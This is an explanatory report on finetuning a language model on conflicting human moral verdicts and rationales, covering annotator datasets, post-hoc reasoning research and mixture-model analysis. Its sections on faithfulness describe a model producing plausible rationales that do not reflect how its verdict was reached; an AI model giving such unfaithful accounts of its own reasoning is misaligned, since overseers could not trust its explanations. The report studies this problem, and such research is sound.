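# Training one model on conflicting human rationales: does its reasoning stay coherent?

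## What does it mean to train one model on conflicting human rationales?

Rationale finetuning means further training a language model to reproduce human verdicts and the reasons people gave for them. A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then finetune it by adjusting it on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want. In rationale finetuning, the examples come from annotators, people who judge cases for researchers and explain each judgment in their own words. "Distilling" rationales is similar, but it usually means training a model on explanations that another model wrote.

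In this report, the *case* is the situation that both the annotators and the model receive. The *verdict* is the judgment on it, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", and is called a label in work on other tasks. The *rationale* is the free-text explanation of the verdict. A *self-rationalizing model* is one model that outputs both the verdict and the rationale. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) contrasts it with a pipeline, where one model writes the rationale and a separately trained model works out the verdict.

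People who judge the same moral case often disagree, and some datasets keep the disagreement instead of settling it by majority vote. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma, each with a verdict and a rationale. A model trained on data like this sees the same case many times, with a different judgment each time. It's not obvious that the reasons it then produces will be consistent with one another.

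### The nurse case

In a hypothetical case, a nurse tells a dying patient that his estranged son has called, although the son has not. Five annotators judge what she did.

| Annotator | Verdict | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | It denies the patient the truth about his last days. |
| B | wrong | It breaks the trust that nurses depend on. |
| C | wrong | It puts words in the son's mouth. |
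| D | acceptable | It comforts him and harms nobody. |
| E | acceptable | It comforts him and harms nobody. |

Real rationales are longer and messier, and some may not support their own verdicts at all. These five do.

### What the training does

In each training example, the input is the case, usually with an instruction to judge it, and the target is one annotator's verdict and rationale. The nurse case therefore yields five examples with the same input but only four different targets, because D and E agree.

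The model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the tokens the annotator actually wrote, and the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the case and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the tokens of the target. The loss is large when the model gave the annotator's words a low probability. The training procedure then shifts the model's parameters slightly so that those words become more probable after that case. The sum commonly leaves out the tokens of the input, a practice that *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes as masking the prompt.

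This sum has no term for whether the rationale supports the verdict. If the model learns to match the two, it learns this from a pattern in the text, where annotators who write "wrong" do not go on to write "it comforts him and harms nobody". The sum also doesn't include the information that the five targets come from five people. With identical inputs, training spreads probability across all five targets.

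Developers can supply the missing information through *annotator conditioning*, which means telling the model, in training and in use, whose judgment to reproduce. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this for two non-moral tasks in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. One was judging how closely two sentences paraphrase each other. The other was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each task had four annotators, and the researchers put an annotator's ID into the input and trained a separate small set of added parameters for each person. The loss is the sum above, conditioned on the annotator $a$ as well as $x$.

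### Verdict-first and rationale-first

The target can put either the verdict or the rationale first. A *verdict-first* model writes "Wrong" and then the reason, while a *rationale-first* model does the reverse. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues built both kinds for natural language inference in *e-SNLI* (2018). *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) compares the two orders on questions about images, using pairs of targets that contain the same answer and rationale and differ only in order.

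If a model writes its verdict first, the written rationale cannot influence that verdict, although the model's internal computation might have drawn on the same considerations before it wrote anything. If the rationale comes first, it can influence the verdict, but the model still has the case as input and may decide from the case alone. Camburu and colleagues prevented this by training a second network to predict the label from only the explanation, a safeguard that a single rationale-first model lacks.

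Annotators often reach a verdict before they write an explanation. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) examines the consequence for medical records, where a generator was given the correct diagnosis before writing each training rationale. A model trained to write its rationale first then learns to predict the diagnosis from text written with that diagnosis known. In use, the diagnosis is unknown, and the model has to predict it from a rationale it generated itself. Human rationales create the same mismatch between training and use when the annotator decides first and explains afterwards.

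### Two kinds of conflict

Annotators A and D give incompatible verdicts. A, B and C give the same verdict, and their disagreement shows only when the case changes. If an old friend of the patient took the nurse's place, B's objection would disappear but A's would remain. If the son had told the nurse she could say he had called, C would have no objection, but the patient would still hear something false.

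Different reasons can be compatible, since an act can be wrong for several reasons at once. They conflict when one annotator would reject the principle behind another's reason. Suppose B objects to lies only because of their effects on a hospital, and would not object to a lie that nobody could ever discover. Then B rejects the principle behind A's objection, although both write "wrong".

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, distinguish these two kinds of conflict in natural language inference, calling them label variation and within-label variation. They sorted annotators' explanations into eight types of reasoning and measured how far the types overlapped. In one of their two datasets, the overlap was 0.62 on items where all four annotators chose the same label and 0.60 on items where they split two against two, so agreement on the label barely predicted agreement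 on the reasoning. It was a better predictor in the other dataset, where the overlaps were 0.76 and 0.56. They also found cases where two annotators gave the same kind of reason for different labels.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of moral cases, had three annotators judge each of 500 short cases. Agreement on verdicts was 0.881. In two of the five groups of cases, annotators could also tick any of ten moral principles. The overlap there (principles both annotators ticked, divided by principles either ticked) was 0.420 for everyday morality and 0.265 for cases about duties. Some of that drop comes from annotators having ten principles to choose from but only two verdicts. The examples are more persuasive than the averages. All three annotators rejected the excuse of someone who refuses to pay a road toll "because I stole this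 car", but only two of them called it irrelevant to the duty to pay.

### Three suspected failures

A *verdict–rationale mismatch* is an output whose rationale supports a different verdict from the one given. A model that has learned from all five annotators could join the verdict of A, B and C to the reason of D and E:

> Wrong. It comforts him and harms nobody.

*Post-hoc rationalization* is harder to exhibit, because the text can be perfectly good. It means that the model produces a rationale to justify a verdict that was fixed without it. Take this output:

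> Wrong. It breaks the trust that nurses depend on.

B wrote the same thing. But suppose the model outputs "wrong" for nearly every case that contains the words "though he has not", whoever is speaking and whatever is at stake. Then its verdict didn't depend on trust in nurses, and what it learned from B's rationale was what people write after "wrong" when a nurse is involved. Wiegreffe and colleagues quote an earlier warning that a self-rationalizing model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

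A *blended argument* joins claims from annotators with incompatible views into an argument that none of them would endorse:

> This lie is wrong. It comforts him and harms nobody, but nurses will repeat lies that harm nobody, and patients will stop believing them.

The reasoning is coherent and leads to "wrong". D and E would accept its opening but reject its verdict. A, B and C would accept the verdict, but each thinks this particular lie already does damage, whether to the patient, to trust or to the son. Not every combination fails this way. An output that listed the objections of A, B and C side by side might satisfy all three, unless B holds the narrow view described above.

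### Four properties that come apart

It is easy to read a fluent rationale and conclude that all is well. At least four separate things could be well or not.

A model's rationale may be *plausible*, meaning that people find it convincing. It may *support the verdict*, meaning that someone who accepted it and knew the case would have reason to give this verdict and not the other. It may be *faithful*, to the degree that it reports what produced the model's verdict. And some annotator may *endorse* the output, accepting verdict and rationale together as their own view. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is standard in research on explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping the two strictly apart. Support and endorsement also each need to be assessed separately once several annotators disagree.

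| Output on the nurse case | Plausible | Supports the verdict | Faithful | Some annotator endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong. It breaks the trust that nurses depend on", where the phrase "though he has not" alone produced the verdict | yes | yes | no | yes, B |
| "Wrong. It comforts him and harms nobody" | yes, until one reads the verdict | no | cannot tell from the text | no |
| The blended argument above | yes | yes | cannot tell from the text | no |
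| "Wrong. Cases with the phrase 'though he has not' usually get this verdict", where the phrase did produce it | no | weakly | yes | no |

The last row is the only output in the table that certainly describes its own origin accurately, even though it looks silly. No annotator would write it, so rationale finetuning gives the model no examples of it. The training rewards text that resembles what people write, and people write plausible reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that when systems learn to write explanations from human examples, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They add that human readers cannot judge faithfulness, because a reader who already knew how the model reached its verdict would not need the explanation. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. In the first row, for example, the phrase and the concern for trust might each have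 contributed to the verdict.

Readers can in principle judge whether a rationale supports its verdict, but the answer depends on the case as well as the rationale. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Moral rationales have the same ambiguity. "He will never learn the truth" could be A's complaint about the nurse or D's reason for thinking that nobody gets hurt. This ambiguity complicates the use of a common tool, the *rationale-only predictor*, a separate model that predicts the verdict from the rationale without seeing the case. When its prediction differs from the stated verdict, the rationale may not match the verdict, or it may just make little sense without the case.

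### Disagreement across outputs and within one

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same input can give different outputs. A finetuned model asked about the nurse twice may write "Wrong. It puts words in the son's mouth" the first time and "Acceptable. It comforts him and harms nobody" the second. These outputs contradict each other, as annotators C and D do.

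Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. Russo and colleagues treat the distribution of human verdicts as the target. They measure the absolute difference between the share of people who say "acceptable" and the share of model outputs that do. For the nurse case the human share is 0.4, so a model that always answers "wrong" has a gap of 0.4, while a model that contradicts itself by answering "acceptable" 40% of the time has a gap of zero. When they prompted existing models, without finetuning them, the gap grew as human disagreement grew, partly because even the best models often repeated a single verdict on contested dilemmas. Someone who wants a single piece of advice could fairly complain that a model that changes its verdict is a poor product, but the reasoning in each answer may be sound.

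Annotator conditioning changes what counts as a correct output. If the model is told to reproduce C's judgment and gives C's reason once and D's the next time, the second output is wrong, even though it's a good human answer. In training, Chen and colleagues treat another annotator's response to the same input as valid but less typical of the person the model is meant to imitate.

Disagreement between annotators doesn't justify a contradiction within a single output, which presents one verdict and one rationale as one judgment. No mixture of coherent annotators contains a person who thinks the nurse acted wrongly *because* she comforted him and harmed nobody. But whether a rationale contradicts its verdict depends on the whole rationale. For example, "Wrong. It comforts him, but it puts words in his son's mouth" includes a point in the nurse's favour and then a stronger objection, as C's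 answer might if someone asked about D's argument.

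## Do human rationales support their own verdicts?

All five rationales in the nurse case support their verdicts, but the case is invented. Real annotators sometimes write explanations that they later no longer endorse. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators reviewed their own explanations after a month or more and did not confirm 221 of 1,933 (11.4%). A model that imitated such data perfectly would give doubtful reasons about as often as the annotators did, so some incoherence in a finetuned model may just be accurate copying.

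The 11.4% figure comes from natural language inference. The three moral datasets described next contain plenty of disagreement, but none had annotators re-examine their own reasons, so the rate for moral rationales is unknown.

### Moral datasets with several verdicts per case

Russo and colleagues drew the 1,618 dilemmas in their Moral Dilemma Dataset from 22,451 posts on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The posts date from the second half of 2024, and the researchers also collected 684,360 direct replies. Forum members can choose among five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the poster is not, everyone is, nobody is, or the post leaves out too much. Russo and colleagues kept only the first two. It's unclear how much this discarded, because they report that the two verdicts together make up 98.6% of the total but also give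 their shares as 63% and 27%, which add up to 90%.

The researchers made the larger cut because language models have probably been trained on this forum, not because of disagreement. They had a model retell each dilemma in neutral terms, asked it three times whether the retelling came from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified as coming from there. The retelling could damage the rationales, because the commenters were replying to the original posts, whereas a model finetuned on the dataset would see the retellings. If a retelling drops a detail that a comment depends on, the comment will look like a bad reason even though it was a good one for the original post.

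Russo and colleagues measure consensus as the share of people who gave the majority verdict. This share is between 0.5 and 0.6 in 324 dilemmas, and each of the four higher bands up to 1.0 has 323 or 324. Counts this even rarely happen by chance, so they are better evidence that the dataset has many contested cases than of how often the forum splits. People's reasons also vary widely. The researchers used a classifier to extract the values that each rationale appeals to, such as autonomy or honesty, and sorted them into 60 groups. The ten most common groups make up only 35.2% of the values in the human rationales.

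*Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduces NormLens, a dataset that pairs photographs with actions. Five annotators per case decided whether the action would be wrong, okay or physically impossible in that setting, and explained why. They were unanimous on 934 cases, split between two options on 1,049, and used all three options on 230. So 58% of the cases are contested, but in 727 of these the annotators split over whether the action was possible, not over whether it was wrong. In the other 552, a quarter of all cases, some annotators said "wrong" and others "okay".

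To check the explanations in NormLens, Han and colleagues showed each one to another worker and discarded it unless that worker agreed with it. On average, 4.59 of the five judgments remained in unanimous cases and 4.51 in two-way splits, a loss of 8% to 10%. The loss was highest, at 14%, where annotators unanimously said "wrong".

These rates resemble the one in VariErr, but they measure something else. The second worker had to say whether they agreed with a statement, so a worker who rejected the verdict might also reject a good reason for it. Han and colleagues also give an example of a bad explanation that does support its verdict. The explanation is that reading a book is okay, whatever the picture shows, because reading is always great. It is bad because it ignores the case.

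The ETHICS study by Machidon and colleagues measures agreement on verdicts separately from agreement on reasons. Annotators overlapped little on moral principles, partly because they had ten to choose from, but they still agreed less on reasons than on verdicts when they had to pick a single reason from a short list. Two annotators agreed 63.2% of the time on why an excuse succeeds or fails, with four options, and 72.7% of the time on why an expectation is fair or unfair, with five. Agreement on verdicts was 88.1% overall. The study had only five annotators, with a broadly Central European background.

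Unfortunately, the format rules out most of the incoherence that matters here. In the everyday cases, annotators ticked principles only after judging an act wrong, so nobody could tick "harm" and then call the act acceptable. Free-text reasons can contradict a verdict, and annotators wrote them for two of the five groups of cases, but Machidon and colleagues left the reasons for later analysis.

### Annotators who went back to their own explanations

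Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed VariErr NLI to tell honest disagreement from error. They took 500 items, each a text and a statement, on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Three of the four new annotators were master's students in computational linguistics, and the fourth was Weber-Genzel. In the first round, the annotators gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. The labels were *entailment* (the statement follows from the text), *contradiction* and *neutral* (neither). This round produced the 1,933 label–explanation pairs, plus 331 "I don't know" answers that the researchers set aside.

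In the second round, the annotators saw all the explanations for an item, including their own, without names. For each one, they answered yes, no or "I don't know" to whether it made sense for its label. An explanation counted as accepted by its author if the author said yes, and by the peers if at least two of the other three annotators did.

| Label | Pairs | Author did not confirm | Peers did not confirm |
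|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 554 | 87 (15.7%) | 108 (19.5%) |
| Neutral | 977 | 61 (6.2%) | 118 (12.1%) |
| Contradiction | 402 | 73 (18.2%) | 106 (26.4%) |
| All | 1,933 | 221 (11.4%) | 332 (17.2%) |

The 221 failures include "I don't know" answers, so not all are outright rejections. "Neutral" is the easiest label to defend, since an annotator only has to say that some information is missing. Annotators stood by 92 of their own neutral explanations that their peers rejected.

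Rationales fail in very different ways. One item concerns Jesuits in Asia who made little effort to convert anyone. An annotator explained the label "entailment" by saying that both sentences suggest the speaker does not understand, but the item has no speaker. All four judges, including the annotator who wrote it, rejected this explanation. It looks like a slip, perhaps an explanation meant for another item.

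Another text puts the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the accompanying statement is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text gives cents and not dollars. This annotator later withdrew the explanation, although two of the three peers thought it made sense. Another annotator had pointed out that the text mentions only how low the price might go, which may have convinced the first. If so, the explanation counts as a failure because the annotator changed their mind, even though it fits "contradiction" as well as it did before.

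Neither example is a strict verdict–rationale mismatch, where the reason supports a different verdict, so the rate of strict mismatches is probably well below 11.4%. Authors may judge their own sentences too generously, which would put the true rate of poor explanations closer to the peers' 17.2%.

The rates also depend heavily on who is judging. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed VariErr with regressions that separate variation between annotators from variation between items. When they modelled 1,907 of the self-judgments, rejection varied greatly between annotators (a standard deviation of 1.19 on the log-odds scale) and hardly at all between items (0.05). They imply that a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations, while one who is a standard deviation stricter rejects about 21%. These estimates are rough because there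 were only four annotators.

The annotators probably differed more in how strictly they judged explanations than in how well they wrote them. In a second model, which also covers judgments of other people's explanations, Chew and colleagues found a large spread between judges (1.08) and almost none between writers (0.13). Four other annotators could easily have produced half or double the failure rate.

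Some of the disagreement in VariErr comes from bad explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured agreement on labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. It rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once they dropped the pairs that the annotators who wrote them had not confirmed. Much disagreement remained, though, as the average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50. Chew and colleagues found that the odds of self-rejection were about a third lower on ambiguous items (an odds ratio of 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92). They derived the ambiguity measure from the annotations themselves, so this result may be partly circular. Still, these results are not evidence that deleting contested cases would be a good way to remove incoherent rationales.

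Unconfirmed explanations can easily end up in training data. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) trained and tested models on a version of VariErr with 1,891 explanations, more than the 1,712 confirmed by the people who wrote them.

### The same words for different verdicts

Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 20,148 social media posts in HateXplain as hate speech, offensive or normal. They highlighted words in the post as their rationale, whereas VariErr's annotators had to write a sentence. Researchers can compare the highlights to check whether people who disagree are looking at the same evidence.

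*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. For the highlighting analysis, the researchers used "boundary cases", posts where annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and nobody chose "normal". These made up 405 of the 950 contested posts in the test set. The researchers compared each pair of annotators' highlights by Jaccard similarity (the number of words both highlighted divided by the number either highlighted), which equals 1 when the two chose exactly the same words.

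Of the pairs who gave different labels, 58.2% had evidence with a similarity above 0.5, and some had a similarity of exactly 1. The average similarity was 0.586 for these pairs and 0.568 for pairs who gave the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.770). The overlap between two people's evidence is therefore almost no help in predicting whether they gave the same label.

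Muhumuza and colleagues take this as evidence that annotators disagree because they set different thresholds for hatred, not because they are careless. The overlap makes it unlikely that many annotators misread the post, but an annotator could still have spotted the obvious slur, highlighted it and picked a label without much thought. Posts like these may also contain only a few words worth highlighting, which would make overlap easy to achieve. And "hate speech" and "offensive" are hardly opposite verdicts, since both condemn the post.

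*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlighted words in HateXplain, so annotators agreed slightly more on the evidence than on the verdict. In HateBRXplain, two experts labelled 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians as offensive or not, and they agreed more on the labels (alpha of 0.75) than on the words (0.62).

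The highlights lack the principle that connects the evidence to the verdict. The same evidence can support opposite verdicts if the principles differ, and free-text rationales have this problem whenever they only cite a fact. Suppose annotators A and D had both explained their verdicts on the nurse with "He is dying", A because a dying man has a special claim to the truth and D because he has a special claim to comfort. Given these unstated principles, both rationales would support their verdicts, and the training data would contain "Wrong. He is dying" and "Acceptable. He is dying" for the same case. An annotator shown either one could reasonably confirm it, so a second round like VariErr's wouldn't remove them.

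### Reasons that come after the verdict

A rationale can support a verdict without having helped produce it. Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that this is normal in moral judgment. In his social intuitionist model, a situation triggers a quick intuition, the intuition produces the verdict, and the person then looks for arguments to support it. Reasoning still matters, but mainly between people, because one person's arguments can prompt new intuitions in another. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict alone, but he thought it rare.

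Haidt's best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt reported that most people immediately call this wrong and then search for reasons. They bring up inbreeding or emotional damage, which the story rules out, and many finally say that they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is. He called this *moral dumbfounding*. Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students for the study behind it (2000), which remained an unpublished manuscript.

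Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) replied in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* that the students may have had reasons all along. Many of the people they asked did not believe that the siblings would be unharmed. Once the researchers took such doubts into account, very few people condemned the act without a reason they accepted. In a dataset, an annotator who disbelieves part of a case will write a rationale that may be the most honest in the set but seems to contradict the case.

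*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) has better data, from about 5,000 website visitors who judged cases in which one person dies so that five others survive a runaway train. Well over 80% accepted turning the train onto a side track where it would kill one man, but only slightly more than 10% accepted pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. A subtler pair of cases differed only in whether the man's body stopped the train or a heavy object behind him did. Just over half accepted the first, and nearly three-quarters accepted the second.

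The researchers then asked people who had judged two paired cases differently to explain why. The standard was lenient, since a justification counted as sufficient if it named any real difference between the cases as the reason. About 30% of these people met it for the side track and the footbridge, and about 13% for the subtler pair.

Hauser and colleagues argued that these verdicts follow principles people can't state, such as that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) showed that people can state some principles more readily than others. About four in five participants could justify treating harmful actions as worse than harmful omissions, but only about a third could justify the distinction between means and side effects. Written rationales will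 therefore describe some of the considerations behind human verdicts well and leave others out almost entirely.

Choice-blindness experiments test whether people will argue for a verdict they never gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. A hidden patch of glue then swapped two of the statements for versions that meant the opposite, leaving the ratings unchanged. When the experimenter asked participants to discuss their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal. Just over half of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer on at least one statement.

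This shows that people can argue sincerely and coherently for a position that those arguments cannot have led them to. It doesn't show that their original ratings had no reasons behind them. In a later experiment with 140 people on political questions, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*) found that opinions moved towards the false answers and were still shifted a week later. The effect was considerably larger among people the researchers had asked for arguments, which suggests that reasons made up after one verdict can help to produce the next.

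Those who think that reasoning drives moral judgment have two main replies. Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, argued that a fast intuition may come from earlier deliberation. Someone who thought hard about eating meat years ago may now react to a steak at once, and the reasons they give would be the real ones, though worked out years earlier. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, ran a more direct test with the story of Julie and Mark. They gave people either a strong or a weak argument in defence of the siblings and had them judge either immediately or after deliberating. The strong argument persuaded more people than the weak one, but only when they had time to think. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning only defends judgments already made, though it concerns an argument that someone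 else supplied.

None of this settles how often annotators come up with their reasons after choosing a verdict. Someone labelling hundreds of cases for pay probably deliberates less than Paxton's participants did, and the usual form asks for a verdict and then an explanation without controlling which the annotator thinks of first. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators explain their own labels, which rules out guesses about someone else's reasons but not annotators' guesses about their own. A second round of judging can remove explanations that don't make sense, but a good argument for a verdict the annotator reached for other reasons will still pass.

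## What does a model learn from conflicting rationales for the same case?

A model can learn to copy human rationales that don't support their verdicts. If every annotator is coherent, as all five are in the nurse case, a model that fitted their answers perfectly would also be coherent, at least within each output, because each output would give one annotator's view. This would hold even if the training data didn't identify the annotators. Real training doesn't achieve a perfect fit, so the model can still produce rationales that don't match their verdicts or that mix arguments from different annotators.

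### A mixture of annotators

Imagine picking one of the five annotators at random and asking for a verdict and a rationale. The probability of getting verdict $v$ with rationale $r$ for case $x$ is

$$P(v, r \mid x) = \sum_a w_a \, P_a(v, r \mid x),$$

where $P_a(v, r \mid x)$ is the probability that annotator $a$ produces that pair. The weight $w_a$ is the share of the case's training examples that come from $a$, so it is 0.2 for each annotator of the nurse case. Statisticians call such a sum a mixture.

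Training pushes a model towards this mixture. If $P$ is the mixture and $Q$ is the model's own distribution over outputs, the average loss on the case is

$$H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q).$$

The first term is the entropy of the annotators' answers, or how unpredictable they are, and no model can reduce it. For the nurse case it is 1.33 nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the mixture and is zero only when the two are the same.

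None of the five annotators would write "Wrong. It comforts him and harms nobody", so every term in the sum is zero and a perfect learner never writes it. The same is true of the blended argument about nurses who repeat harmless lies. If some annotators do write rationales that don't match their verdicts, the model's mismatch rate is the weighted average of theirs.

A language model doesn't pick an annotator first, though. It writes one token at a time, and the mixture for the next token $s_t$ is

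$$P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \sum_a P(a \mid x, s_{<t}) \, P_a(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}),$$

where $s_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The weights are now $P(a \mid x, s_{<t})$, the probability that annotator $a$ is the source of the text so far. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $w_a$ times the probability that $a$ would have written that text. In the nurse case, the weights change as follows:

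| Written so far | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Wrong." | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| "Wrong. It" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| "Wrong. It breaks" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The word "It" doesn't change the weights because all five rationales start with it. After "breaks", only B is left, so the rest of the output is B's. A model that gives the rationale first would narrow the options in the same way but in a different order. "It comforts" would leave only D and E, who both say "acceptable".

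This argument covers mismatches and blends but not post-hoc rationalization, because two models could assign the same probabilities to every output and still reach their verdicts in different ways.

Neural networks approximate this kind of inference on small artificial problems. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on sequences from sources that changed each time. In some experiments, the sources were a mixture of three families. Feder compared the networks with an ideal Bayesian predictor that knows the family of sources and how common each source is. On a source from outside the training family, the theoretically predicted loss was 2.237 bits and the network's loss was 2.309 bits.

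In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) describe how an ideal predictor's beliefs about a hidden source sharpen as it sees more text. According to *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), the transformers in that study, trained on a process with three hidden states, internally encoded probabilities over those states much as an ideal predictor would.

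### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia whose authors have incompatible beliefs. Its articles are lists of propositions, such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, and the three types are equally common.

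Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them, without any information about their authors. Of the articles the network wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. The articles contradict one another, but most are individually consistent with one set of beliefs, as expected from training on a mixture of authors.

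The network had also learned to tell the authors apart. A linear classifier given only the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. That may be close to the maximum. If each proposition is one token and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an O-type author will pick the first five propositions all from the same set one time in 16. Such an article can't yet be distinguished from an A-type or B-type one, so the best possible accuracy would be about 97.9%.

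Andreas could also steer the network by starting it from the average internal state for A-type articles. It then produced A-type text in 89% of samples and O-type text in the rest.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to imitate coherent authors from incoherent data, but it provides little evidence about how often a network fails to do so. An article that starts with A-type propositions and drifts into B-type ones would count as O-type, so Andreas's categories can't distinguish a blend from a faithful imitation of a contradictory author. The O-type share is slightly above the expected third, and the excess could be blends or sampling noise. The experiment also has no cases judged by several authors and no verdicts that a rationale could contradict.

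Andreas also discusses a more realistic example, a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A review is a little like a rationale, and its rating is like a verdict. A single unit in the network predicted whether a rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. So a network can learn the overall attitude behind a real text without seeing the verdict. But praise and complaint are much easier to tell apart than two moral principles that both condemn a lie.

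### Where real training falls short

Andreas doesn't claim that real language models distinguish the authors in their training data this cleanly. The paper opens with a passage that no single author with coherent beliefs would write. In it, a 2022 model wrote that someone never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that their mother always made it for them when they were a child.

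Text that several annotators could have written is one likely source of trouble. For example, "He is dying" could come from either A or D. After "Wrong. He is dying", an ideal learner still gives D no weight, because it uses the verdict as well as the latest words. A real model might rely too much on the latest words and continue with D's "and it comforts him".

Small chances of this add up over a long rationale. Suppose that a rationale contains four such passages and that at each one the model has a 5% chance of switching to another annotator. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one switch is

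$$1 - 0.95^4 = 0.185,$$

or 18.5%. With ten such passages it would be 40%. The 5% is invented, and the sum shows only that a model can be right at nearly every step and still go wrong in a good share of its outputs.

Some switches between annotators do no damage. A switch from D to E changes nothing, and a switch from A to B adds a second objection to the same act, which might be fine. But if a switch is equally likely to lead to any of the other four annotators, it changes the verdict 60% of the time.

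The loss also penalizes a model only slightly for giving a rationale that doesn't match its verdict. A model might learn how common each verdict and each rationale is for the nurse case, but not which ones go together. It would then pair "wrong" with the comfort rationale in 24% of outputs ($0.6 \times 0.4$) and "acceptable" with one of the objections in another 24%, so 48% of its outputs would be mismatched. But its average loss would be only 0.67 nats higher than a perfect learner's.

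With two possible verdicts, this penalty is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats per example, however long the rationale is, because a two-way choice can't carry more information than that about the rationale. If a rationale has 100 tokens and each adds about 2 nats to the loss, the link between verdict and rationale accounts for at most roughly a third of one percent of the total. Training can still pick up regularities this small, and models already learn to keep track of earlier words from grammar. But a model with a low loss can still often give rationales that don't match its verdicts.

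The same reasoning suggests that a model may learn the link between verdict and rationale better from contested cases. If all annotators say "wrong" and the model can predict this from the case, the written verdict adds no information about the rationale, so ignoring it doesn't increase the loss. When annotators split, the verdict helps predict the rationale. This argument is based on the loss, not on experimental results.

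Data on each case is also limited, even in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which has about 32 judgments per dilemma. For a new case, the model has no judgments and must use other cases to estimate what people would say. Suppose it has often seen annotators mention trust in hospitals, but has rarely seen whether those annotators also object to lies that nobody could discover. It then has little evidence about which claims the same person would accept. Andreas suggests that even a few documents with information about their authors might help, which is the idea behind annotator conditioning.

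In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained networks from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct derivation and once with a false one. When the false derivations followed a consistent rule, the networks roughly reproduced the even split. Where both derivations were the same length, the correct one received 46.7% to 49.3% of the probability, depending on the network's size. Limited capacity can also produce text that matches no source.

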